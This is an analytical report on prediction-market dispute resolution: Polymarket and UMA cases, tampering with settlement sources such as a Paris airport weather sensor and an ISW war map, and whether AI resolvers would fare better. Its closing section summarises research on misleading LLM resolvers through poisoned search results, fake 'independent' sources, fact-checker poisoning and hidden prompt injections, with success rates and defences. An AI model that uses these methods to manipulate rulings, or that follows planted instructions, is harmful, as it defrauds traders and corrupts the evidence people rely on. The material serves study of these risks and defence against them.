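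Most traders forecast the outcome correctly. Yes never traded above 20 cents near the end, according to Polymarket Guide. The guide suggests that many of the loudest Yes supporters were newcomers who didn't know about UMA's earlier rulings.

#### UMA's defence

Losing traders accused large token holders of rigging the vote. Lambur replied that there was no evidence of manipulation and repeated UMA's argument that voters want to protect the value of their tokens.

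The vote totals partly support him. The Defiant reports that UMA's ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote. Even if those ten held the same share in the final round and all voted No, about 90% of the remaining votes also went to No. But every voter could guess from the May ruling how the others would vote, and UMA penalises voters in the minority, so the margin is weak evidence of what voters thought about the jacket.

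No is better defended by its consistency with the May ruling than by the voters' incentives. Traders had relied on that ruling, and a similar outfit had just failed to qualify. But Yes had the stronger case on the contract's text, because the rules deferred to credible reporting and most of the reporting called the outfit a suit. Either ruling would have disappointed traders who had based their bets on relevant information.

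#### Other vague words

The word "permanent" held up the $345 million contract on peace between the United States and Iran. The two countries announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, as Dina reports. Nobody can know on the day of an announcement whether an end to hostilities will last, so a resolver has to decide whether "permanent" describes what the parties promised or what will actually happen.

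Polymarket traders even disputed a contract about Polymarket itself. In November 2025, the company opened its US exchange to a small group of testers, and traders argued over whether that made the exchange "live". Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the question went to a token vote. Polymarket presumably knew more than anyone about the launch, but traders disagreed about what "live" meant, not about what had happened.

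### When the letter departs from the purpose

The contract on the 2025 US government shutdown clearly tied the outcome to a government website. As a result, people who had picked 12 November, the day President Trump signed the funding bill, lost to those who had picked the 13th.

Those traders presumably wanted to bet on Congress and the president, not on how quickly an office updates its website. But someone who read the rules closely and bought the 13th would also have had a grievance if the resolver had ignored the wording. An AI resolver can follow the letter of the rules or their purpose, depending on its prompt, but it cannot satisfy both groups.

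The 2026 contract on Strategy, the company formerly called MicroStrategy, involved a similar delay between an event and its public record, but this time the rules did not state that the date of the record was decisive. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, reproduces the rules of a contract in the same series for 30 June. It pays Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title, and the main source for deciding the outcome is information from the company and the blockchain. Galaxy (2026) describes the same rules for the whole series.

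Strategy reported in a regulatory filing on 1 June that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. After Polymarket added its note about late confirmation, token holders ruled No. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes a trader, 0xDinosaur, who objected that "a filing date and a transaction date are different things". The trader had paid about $35,000 for 49,696 Yes shares, roughly 70 cents each.

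The practical case for No is that the rules set a deadline for the sale but none for the evidence, so a contract might have to stay open for months in case a sale came to light. But here a one-day wait would have been enough, and the evidence came from the source named in the rules. Yes was the more natural answer under the original wording.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in New York on 3 July. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), they argue that the note changed the question from whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by 31 May to whether anyone had publicly confirmed a sale by then.

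A fixed model with a locked prompt would have prevented the late note, but whoever set its running time would still have decided the outcome, probably without realising it. If the model ran at midnight on 31 May, it would find no announced sale and rule No. If it ran two days later, it would find the filing and should rule Yes.

### What an AI ruling would have added to the suit market

Supporters of AI resolvers can argue that a locked model provides a known procedure for interpreting a vague word. If the market had used one, any trader could have run it on the first news reports on the evening of 24 June and seen the result. The price would have moved quickly towards zero or a dollar, and traders would not have spent two weeks and most of $242 million betting on how token holders would define a suit.

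The opposing view is that traders would have bet on the model's definition instead. Suppose that, before the summit, a trader saw a 5% chance of a conventional suit and a 30% chance of a borderline outfit. A Yes share is worth 35 cents if the model would count the borderline outfit as a suit, and 5 cents if it would not. A trader who has no idea how the model would classify the outfit should pay 20 cents. Someone who has shown the model pictures of the May outfit has a good idea which value is right, and can make about 15 cents a share from people who haven't.

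This advantage already existed under UMA, since anyone who knew about the May ruling could predict the next one. Traders were furious anyway. Hall wants an AI judge to be predictable, but UMA's predictability in this case did not help people who did not know about the May ruling.

Whether a model would have done better depends on the question in its prompt. At least three were reasonable:

- Does the outfit meet the technical definition of a suit? A menswear expert interviewed by Wired thought that it did, according to The Defiant.
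- Would most people call it a suit? The same expert thought that they would not.
- Did most credible outlets call it a suit? DL News found that they did.

The same evidence supports Yes or No depending on which question is asked. A prompt that specified one of these questions would have given traders a known procedure. Most of the improvement would have come from specifying the question rather than from using a model, since human voters could have followed the same instruction if it had been in the rules.

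If the prompt had only repeated the word "suit", traders would have been betting on how the model would interpret it. *Polymarket Embroiled in $160M Controversy Over Whether Zelensky Wore a Suit* (2025) reports that the chatbot Grok answered that Zelensky "wore a suit in June 2025". A resolver that gave the same answer would have paid everyone who lost under UMA. One chatbot reply is weak evidence of how a model would rule if given the full contract and the May precedent, but it shows that replacing UMA with a model could have reversed the payout.

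Another option is to accept that the contract has no right answer and pay both sides 50 cents a share. UMA allows this, and it got 0.02% of the final vote. A split rewards anyone who can create doubt, even though it looks fair. Yes shares fell to about 4 cents when the vote closed. A trader who bought at that price would make 46 cents a share from a split just by persuading the resolver that the question was unclear.

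### Whether models read the same words the same way

A known procedure requires a model whose reading of the contract stays the same after a trivial change to the question. In repeat runs by Wen and colleagues, the most consistent models nearly always gave the same answer all three times. This is somewhat encouraging, but repeating a question does not test whether a trivial change to it would alter the answer.

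But the three runs repeated the same wording, so they didn't test whether rewording a question would change the answer. A model could score 100% on repetition while always answering Yes to one version of a question and always answering No to another. Kota's debate experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because a small difference in the prompt may have lowered accuracy there.

A direct test of a model's stability would keep the evidence fixed and vary the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the ruling. The tester could swap the order of the two sides' arguments, or ask whether Zelensky "wore a suit" and then whether he "failed to wear a suit", and measure the share of contracts on which the ruling changes. The test should use contracts with vague wording, because almost any model would look stable on contracts about football scores.

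Even slight instability in an AI's rulings would give power to whoever writes the prompt. Suppose a harmless-looking change to the prompt has a 10% chance of reversing the ruling on a borderline case. If a contract's creator tries ten such changes and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one reverses the ruling is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The creator could then use that version of the prompt, which would look like an ordinary question to traders who inspected it.

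### What better drafting could prevent

Many of these disputes might never have arisen if the contracts had contained one more sentence.

| Contract | What caused the dispute | A clause that could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Khamenei "out" by 28 February | Uncertain time of death | No wins unless an official statement dates the death before the deadline |
| Venezuela's election | Two standards that disagreed | The official result overrides press reports, or the reverse |
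| Zelensky's suit | The meaning of "suit" | Yes wins if three of five named outlets call the outfit a suit |
| US–Iran peace | The meaning of "permanent" | Yes wins if both governments sign a text that declares a permanent end to hostilities |
| US shutdown | A website that changed a day late | The date on which the president signs the funding bill counts |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale | No deadline for evidence | A sale counts if the company discloses it within a week of the deadline |

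These clauses are easy to write with hindsight, but a drafter in May 2025 would have had to foresee that menswear experts and the public would disagree about a jacket. Precise wording can also replace one problem with another. The shutdown contract named a website, which made the source clear but let a late update to the site decide the payout.

Studies disagree on how well a contract's wording predicts disputes. The Free Systems team identified disputed contracts fairly well from flaws in their rules, but Wen and colleagues found that the text barely helped their models. Even a link between flawed wording and disputes would not prove that rewording prevents them, because contracts on messy events may be both harder to draft and more likely to cause arguments.

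Wen and colleagues also found that sports accounted for 31.5% of the 558 disputed events in their data, more than politics (20.4%) or crypto (16.7%). The outcome of a sports contract seldom depends on the meaning of a word. UMA estimates that over 80% of disputes concern timing, which also suggests that better definitions would not prevent most disputes, though clearer deadlines might prevent some.

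Better definitions could still protect a lot of money. All the disputed events that Wen and colleagues found, up to October 2025, had a combined trading volume of about $972 million. The suit contract's $242 million is roughly a quarter of that. A platform with limited time could focus on contracts once they attract heavy trading, although changing the rules at that point would affect existing bets.

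AI could help most before trading opens. A platform could give a draft contract to several models, ask them to invent awkward scenarios, and have each model rule on every scenario under several phrasings of the question. If the rulings differ, the drafter rewrites the contract. For the Strategy contract, one obvious scenario would have been that the company made a sale on the last day and announced it the next morning. A model's inconsistency is useful here because it points to words that need a definition. Its mistakes also do little harm, since a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the drafter's time and nobody has yet placed a bet.

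Platforms may not have much financial reason to do this work. Struct shows about $43,000 in fees on $12 million of trading in the sister contract for 30 June. At that rate, the $138 million traded in the last six days of the suit dispute would generate about $500,000. Lawsuits could give platforms more reason. Wood and Bush are asking for the full dollar on each of their Yes shares, and for triple damages.

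## Tampering with the sources that settle a market

Clear wording helps only if nobody changes the evidence it refers to. A contract that names one thermometer or one map as its resolution source is easy to settle, but even an honest resolver will pay the wrong side if someone has heated the thermometer or redrawn the map. Polymarket appears to have paid out on altered evidence on a war contract in November 2025 and on a Paris weather contract in April 2026. In March 2026, bettors threatened a journalist who would not change a report. In an older case, a crypto lending program relied on a market price that one trader could push up.

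### The Paris temperature spikes

Polymarket runs daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until 19 April 2026, it settled them with readings from an automatic weather station that Météo-France, the national forecaster, owns at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's temperature reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Each spike set the day's high. On 15 April, the air had been cooling since late afternoon, but the reading then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes and the humidity fell sharply.

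One trader bet $119 on the contract for 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The bet was that 18°C would not be the day's high, so the trader did not need to predict an exact temperature. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual one, and the trader later deleted the account. For the earlier spike, DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* identifies an account less than a month old that bet $735 on a high of 21°C and won nearly $14,000. (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that the big winners on both days had bet on 22°C.)

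The evidence of tampering is strong but circumstantial. No other station in the area recorded the second spike. Météo-France inspected the equipment and filed a police complaint that cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the data. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heater held near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees and leave no obvious trace. The hairdryer mentioned in most retellings is a guess from online forums.

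Nobody has publicly tied the winning accounts to a person at the sensor. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In July, the regulator still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and mentioned no arrests.

#### The attacker's sum in Paris

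Suppose, purely for the calculation, that the person who placed the $119 bet also heated the sensor. A $119 stake and a $21,398 profit imply about 21,517 shares at 0.55 cents each. If the equipment and the trip to the airport cost $200, the attack's cost per share, *C*/*N*, is 0.93 cents. The attack is then profitable on average if the chance of winning, *s*, is above about 1.5%. At an 80% chance, the expected profit is

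21,517 × 0.80 − $119 − $200 ≈ $16,900.

This calculation leaves out the risk of prosecution, which is probably the largest deterrent. If the attacker had a 10% chance of being caught, a penalty as bad as losing $169,000 would cancel the expected profit.

The low share price matters as much as the cheap equipment. Shares cost half a cent, so traders must have thought the day's high was almost certain not to change. An attacker gets the best price in the evening, when a natural rise is least likely, but a sudden spike also looks most suspicious then.

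Polymarket has since switched to a station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. The same attack could work again there unless the new sensor is better guarded.

### The Myrnohrad map

In November 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. Polymarket settled it using a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that, shortly before the market settled, somebody at ISW edited the map to show Russian control of a key intersection. There was no sign of such an advance on the ground.

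Traders had put $1.3 million into the contract, which resolved to Yes. Profits reached 33,000%, which implies that some traders had paid about 0.3 cents a share. By the following morning the edit had disappeared, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town.

ISW confirmed on 17 November that an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" was made on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and said it was removed before normal work began on the 16th. The timing is still unclear, because 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was early morning in Washington and many hours before the night ISW named.

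On 18 November, ISW removed a researcher's name from its map credits and website. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. The motive remains an allegation, because nobody has published evidence that the researcher placed a bet or took money from someone who had.

Traders also suspect an earlier change to ISW's map. On 29 October, just before a contract settled, the map showed that Russia had taken a railway in Kupiansk, while two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not. This is much weaker evidence of tampering, because careful mapmakers often disagree about a moving front.

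### The threats against Emanuel Fabian

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh without hurting anyone. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under its rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. Yes should therefore win if the explosion came from an intact warhead, and No if it came from the debris of an interception.

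The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of that day. A Discord user then noticed that the Israeli military's daily report did not mention a strike. Traders bet another $7 million while they argued, and some stood to win more than $1 million.

*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes attempts to make Fabian, a journalist, change a story. Strangers first wrote politely to ask for a correction. Somebody then circulated a forged screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to promise one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. Finally, someone calling himself Haim, who claimed to be facing a $900,000 loss, sent death threats that included details about Fabian's family and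 a 90-minute deadline.

Fabian went to the police and left the report unchanged. But he told The Washington Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail "doesn't really matter" to most readers. A reporter has little reason to defend a trivial detail at personal risk, which makes minor facts good targets for tampering.

The threats are well documented. The Washington Post saw the messages, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would give their details to the authorities. The senders' real names are not public. Fabian based the report on first responders, video of a large explosion and, he says, verbal confirmation from the military. When the newspaper asked the military about the blast, a spokesperson had nothing to add. Token holders had not settled the contract at that point.

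The wording made the No side's task easier, because No would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. Those bettors only had to remove or discredit the confirmation, not prove an interception. If Haim really had $900,000 at risk, each percentage point added to the chance of a No ruling was worth at least $9,000 to him.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a crypto platform where people could borrow against their holdings, which a program valued automatically from market prices. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of MNGO, Mango's thinly traded token, and then borrowed against contracts that had gained value as MNGO rose. Prosecutors put the amount at about $110 million, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint*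 (2023) gives $116 million. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Eisenberg returned $67 million under a settlement with Mango's token holders.

In a hypothetical case, a trader holds contracts that gain as much value as 200 million tokens do. The token normally costs 5 cents, and few people trade it, so a few million dollars of buying lifts the price to 55 cents. The contracts have now gained $100 million on paper, and the program lends against that gain. When the buying stops, the price falls back, but the trader has already withdrawn the loan.

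The program correctly read the inflated price that exchanges were showing, and that price was a true record of trades Eisenberg had arranged. A heated thermometer also registers real heat, but it gives a false reading of the air around it.

#### The court rulings

Eisenberg admitted the trading and called it a "successful and legal trading strategy". A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department described the case as its first of manipulation on an open crypto market.

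In 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg misrepresented anything important. Mango's program itself had measured the collateral, the platform had no terms of service, and prosecutors had not shown that Eisenberg promised to repay.

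WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court gave weight to Mango's design only when assessing what happened on Mango. The court judged trading on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, so it did not rule that traders may manipulate any price that a program reads.

Prosecutors filed their appeal on 22 December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies repayment, that Mango's user guide set conditions for loans, and that people controlled the program and could pause it. If the acquittal stands, it may be hard to convict someone of defrauding an automated resolver when all the data it read were accurate. That defence would be weaker for someone who forged a document or heated a sensor, because the evidence would be false.

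### What an AI resolver would have done

Nobody has tested AI models on these four cases, so the table gives likely outcomes. It assumes that Fabian gave in and that the contract named his report as its source.

| Case | Reads only the named source | Reads widely and judges for itself | Reads widely but must follow the named source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Pays on the false high | Probably notices that nearby stations disagree | Pays on the false high |
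| Myrnohrad | Rules Yes | Probably rules No, or waits | Rules Yes |
| Fabian | Rules No | Could go either way, because there is so little evidence | Rules No |
| Mango | Accepts the inflated price | Might find the sudden rise suspicious | Accepts the inflated price |

A model that can read only the named source is no better than a simple script at detecting tampering. If the source gives a temperature of 22°C, the model has nothing to compare it with.

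A model that draws on many sources would have had plenty of evidence to consider in the Paris case. Kennedy and colleagues report that members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike to Météo-France. By the next morning, a web search might have turned up their posts and readings from neighbouring stations.

But the model could have used this evidence only if its instructions allowed it. If the rules pay on the highest temperature "recorded at the station", 22°C is the correct answer, because the station did record it. A model told to follow the source would have to pay on 22°C even with conclusive evidence that somebody had tampered with the sensor. Its written reasoning might alert people to the problem, but the money would still go to the wrong side.

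Whoever writes the prompt could add an exception for tampering. That would restore some of the discretion that Hall and Gensyn want to remove, and every losing trader would have a reason to claim that the exception applied. In the Kupiansk case, for example, traders who had bet on No could have pointed to two rival maps. The model would then have had to decide whether the difference came from fraud or from honest disagreement among mapmakers.

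The Fabian case is harder because there was little public evidence of whether a warhead or an intercepted missile had caused the explosion. If Fabian had changed the report, the model would have found a correction, a video of a blast large enough to suggest a warhead, and a military report that mentioned no strike. In Kota's published examples of shared errors, models ruled No when the evidence for Yes was incomplete, and the 48-hour rule would also have made a No ruling more likely here.

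Mango needed constantly updated prices, so having a model spend several minutes reading the news before each loan would have been impractical. It could perhaps have reviewed only very large loans. Even then, checking the price on several exchanges might not have helped, because when a token becomes expensive on one exchange, traders buy it on the others to resell, which raises the price there too. The model would have had to look for a reason for the sudden price rise and delay the loan if it found none.

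### When reading more sources helps

Reading more sources protects a resolver only if an attacker has to corrupt each one separately. Suppose that, before checking a map, there is a 1% chance that Russia has taken a particular intersection. A good map shows a real capture 95% of the time and wrongly shows one 2% of the time, so it is 47.5 times as likely to show a capture if one happened than if one did not. Seeing a capture on the map therefore raises the probability from 1% to about 32%.

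A second map showing the same capture raises the probability to about 96% if it was made independently and is just as reliable, but leaves it at 32% if its makers copied the first. If somebody with a bet on Yes controls the first map, it will show a capture whether or not one happened, so neither the map nor any copies of it should move the estimate from 1%. A model that mistakes a copy for independent evidence would still estimate about 96%.

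Weather stations are nearly independent of one another. To fake a warm evening across Paris, an attacker would have to heat several sensors in different places at the same time, and each would add to the cost and the risk of arrest. This protection requires separate instruments, so a model that read ten websites republishing the airport's data would be no safer than one that read the airport's data directly.

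News reports about a war often look independent but rely on the same source. Major news outlets use ISW's maps, so a newspaper graphic that shows the same advance may add no new evidence. One of the people pressing Fabian to change his report complained that another outlet was already quoting it, and attached a screenshot from The Economic Times, an Indian news site. A model that counted both articles as confirmation would have been relying on Fabian's reporting alone.

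Copies of a source can still help expose tampering that happens after they were made. If Fabian had rewritten his report five days after the blast, older articles would have preserved the first version, and a model could have flagged the change. But when a false report is published early, copies can keep it in circulation after the source is corrected. ISW removed the false edit to its map within hours, but any outlet that had already used the map might have kept showing the advance.

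Having the model read more sources also gives attackers more places to publish material aimed at the model itself. For many small facts, such as what exploded in a forest or what one airport sensor recorded, there may be only one original source.

### Whether exchanges should list such contracts

Some critics would stop exchanges from offering contracts on facts that are easy to alter. Their best argument is that tampering harms people who never placed a bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the Charles de Gaulle sensor for take-offs and landings, and Hallali told Insurance Journal that false data could be dangerous. A more careful resolver would reduce an attacker's chance of winning, but an attacker who wrongly expected to win could still hurt people. Fabian, for example, received death threats even though the report never changed.

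US law already allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that the CFTC told exchanges in March 2026 guidance that they are the front-line regulators responsible for meeting this standard. In the same guidance, the CFTC also urged them to consult regulators before listing vulnerable contracts, such as bets on an athlete's injury, according to Unchained's *CFTC proposes its first formal prediction markets rule to vet event contracts*.

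The word "readily" is vague. One way to apply it, based on the attacker's formula, is to compare the cost of altering the evidence with the amount a trader could win. Traders bet a total of about $1.4 million on the two suspicious Paris contracts, and a cheap heater may have been enough to decide both. A contract on a national election can attract far more money and still be safer, because so many outlets report the result.

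#### The rules under discussion

In March, the CFTC asked for public comment in *Prediction Markets* (2026) on how its existing rules should apply to these exchanges. It proposed a new rule on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The rule would replace a blanket ban on five kinds of contract, including those on war, terrorism and assassination, with a review of whether each contract is against the public interest. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the proposal favours contracts on combined sports results, such as a final score, over bets on one person's actions.

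Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* explains that the CFTC considers narrow events that someone can control, such as the number of penalties a referee gives, easier to manipulate than broad competitive results.

That test would not have singled out the Paris contracts, because nobody controls the weather, though someone could apparently reach the sensor. To catch such contracts, an exchange or a regulator would also have to ask who can alter the evidence used to settle them.

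DeFi Rate's *CFTC Readies Prediction Market Rules as Innovation Advisory Committee Weighs Market Limits* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised rule amendments on product governance and market design at an advisory committee meeting in August. Participants at the meeting disagreed about whether exchanges should ever list certain contracts.

Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced the BETS OFF Act in March. According to The Washington Post, bets on Maduro's ouster and on strikes on Iran helped inspire it. Its full title refers to "Sensitive Operations and Federal Functions", so it may not cover weather contracts.

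#### The exchanges' reply

The exchanges have responded with safeguards. In June, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, and Polymarket introduced controls against abusive trading, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. Supporters also argue that these markets give the public better information about what will happen, and that a broad ban would lose this benefit.

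Employment checks could stop a mapmaker from betting on a map under their own name. They would do little to stop an outsider who uses a heater to tamper with a source, or a mapmaker whose friend places the bet. They would also do nothing for sources that never agreed to settle bets. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW "strenuously objects" to this use of its maps.

US rules have limited reach. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated. The French regulator, ANJ, found that the exchange had no system for checking the identity of French and European users. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block the website. Polymarket announced in August that it had challenged the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026), which adds that people can still get around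 the block.

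## Text planted to mislead an AI resolver

Someone who can't tamper with a thermometer or edit a map can still publish a false story about what it showed. The story might fool a person as easily as a language model, but a model may also follow instructions hidden in a web page or be swayed by wording that has no bearing on the facts. An attacker can test the planted text on the same model before betting any money.

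### Where an outsider can interfere

Suppose a contract pays holders of Yes shares if the mayor of a small town resigns by 30 June, and an AI resolver settles it by searching the web. The mayor hasn't resigned, but somebody who holds Yes shares wants the resolver to rule that she has.

| Step in the ruling | What the outsider can influence |
|---|---|
| The model reads the rules and its prompt | Nothing, unless the outsider created the contract |
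| The model writes search queries | The outsider can't write them, but can guess them from the contract's wording |
| A search engine returns pages | Which pages exist, and what comments appear on them |
| Software turns the pages into text | Whether that text includes passages that human visitors never see |
| The model weighs the evidence | How official the sources look, how many seem to agree, and how they phrase their case |
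| The model answers Yes, No or "too early" | Nothing directly, but any reasons the model publishes can help with another attempt |

Planted text has to get through several of these steps, and its chance of success is the product of its chances at each. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured two of them separately. They tested three open-source programs that search the web and write reports, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to a search result from a page that anyone can post on, such as a Reddit thread. (They altered the results inside their own software, so the public never saw the fakes.) In one program, Co-STORM, the altered page came up in 60.6% of runs. When it did, the report mentioned the invented name 50.6% of the time.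 The overall success rate was therefore

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or about 31%.

A mayor's resignation would probably be harder to fake than a restaurant, because the mayor's office can deny the resignation, while nobody has written that the invented restaurant doesn't exist. Even among recommendations, the results depended heavily on what was being recommended. Once the search returned the altered page, the programs recommended an invented roadside assistance service at least two-thirds of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time.

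Excluding pages that the public can edit stopped the attack but made the reports worse. That loss would probably matter less for a resolver, because many contracts require credible reporting rather than forum posts.

### False reports written to be found

A false report is most likely to mislead an AI resolver when there are few true ones. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested this on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They invented 56 harmless falsehoods on subjects with almost no coverage, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page for each and then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited a planted page included any warning about it.

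Guerra and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content or merely listed it as a source, so the 31% is not the share of answers that were wrong. An attack could count even if the model called the story unconfirmed, and a resolver that treated the page that way might correctly rule No.

The choice of website mattered most. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared in an answer. Pages on an established site, or on new sites submitted to Google, appeared in 42% of answers, and Google took up to two days to index them. An attacker who wants to publish in the last hour before a ruling therefore needs a site that search engines already check often.

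Fake details were most effective when attached to breaking news, which is a problem for contracts on wars and sudden resignations. A contract may also close while reliable reports are still scarce. On the one heavily covered subject in the experiment, the Epstein files, the planted page appeared in only 11% of answers. One page is weak evidence, but the result fits the expectation that a national election would be harder to fake than the capture of a village.

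Propaganda can reach chatbots in the same way. Guerra and colleagues cite work by Alyukov and others showing that several popular chatbots used Kremlin-linked websites as sources. Alyukov's team attributed this to gaps in reliable coverage, not to the volume of propaganda. Reliable coverage of a small Ukrainian town could be scarce enough for propaganda to mislead an AI resolving a contract on who controls the town, even if the propagandists had never heard of the contract.

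#### Fake agreement between sources

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens once a model has found the false pages. The researchers asked 13 models for 44 recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top ten search results with fakes. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the attacker's product.

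| What the fake results contained | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One source that looked official | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cited one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

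One fake source made to look independent misled Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time, two misled it 55% of the time, and three misled it 77% of the time. Repeating the same source made little difference, so the model was fairly good at ignoring plain copies but poor at noticing that several different-looking sites had one author. This weakens Hall's advice to draw on several independent sources, because an attacker can create several that only appear independent.

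Chen and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt that told models to examine their sources, cross-check claims and watch for injected instructions. It cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Cross-checking is of limited use when the attacker also wrote the pages the model checks against.

The choice of model affected how often attacks succeeded far more than the prompt did. No attack in the table succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini. All these figures apply only if the attacker has already got the fakes into the top search results, which is the hard part for a new website.

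#### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

The experiment closest to a market ruling is *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested an attack on two fact-checking programs, DEFAME and InFact. The programs break a claim into smaller questions, look up evidence on each and then rule that the claim is supported or refuted. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini. The team used only claims that the programs had judged correctly before the attack, so every reversal was a new error.

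In a test of two AI fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, each claim came with about 820 genuine pieces of evidence. Adding roughly eight fake passages per claim, each at most 30 words long, reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's. Adding eight times as many reversed 64% and 60%.

The defences helped only partly. Rewording the claim lowered the smaller attack's success rate to 39% on both programs. A filter that removed suspiciously similar passages lowered it to about 26%. A third defence looks for unnatural prose, but the fakes read much like the genuine evidence.

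He and colleagues put the fakes directly into the collection that the programs searched, so they did not have to get a search engine to find them. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models. Still, the experiment shows that a large amount of genuine evidence is not enough protection, because a program reads only the few passages that best match each question, and an attacker can write passages that match.

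The paper also found that explaining a verdict can help an attacker. The attacker first asked the program about the claim and read its reasons, then aimed most of the fakes at the points on which the verdict depended. When the team spread the fakes evenly instead, the attack's success rate against InFact fell from 46% to 34%. Publishing a draft ruling with its reasons helps honest traders check it, but also shows attackers which facts to fake before the final ruling.

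### Instructions hidden in web pages

In a prompt injection attack, a web page contains instructions addressed to the model, which may then obey the page instead of its operator. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and other internet records and confirmed about 15,300 cases of such instructions. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

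Many of the planted instructions came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems from using their content, but about 1,500 were meant to improve or damage somebody's reputation. One website had over 500 pages with instructions for AI systems to trust it on a subject and distrust every other source, which is close to what a dishonest trader would want a resolver to read.

Most of these instructions don't work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the software kept the page's structure, so the model could tell a heading from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Keeping the structure is an easy precaution for anyone building a resolver.

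Results from He and colleagues also suggest that injection is only slightly more effective than a plain false statement. In the smaller attack, passages that told DEFAME which verdict to give reversed 19.3% of its rulings, compared with 17.8% for passages that simply stated the falsehood.

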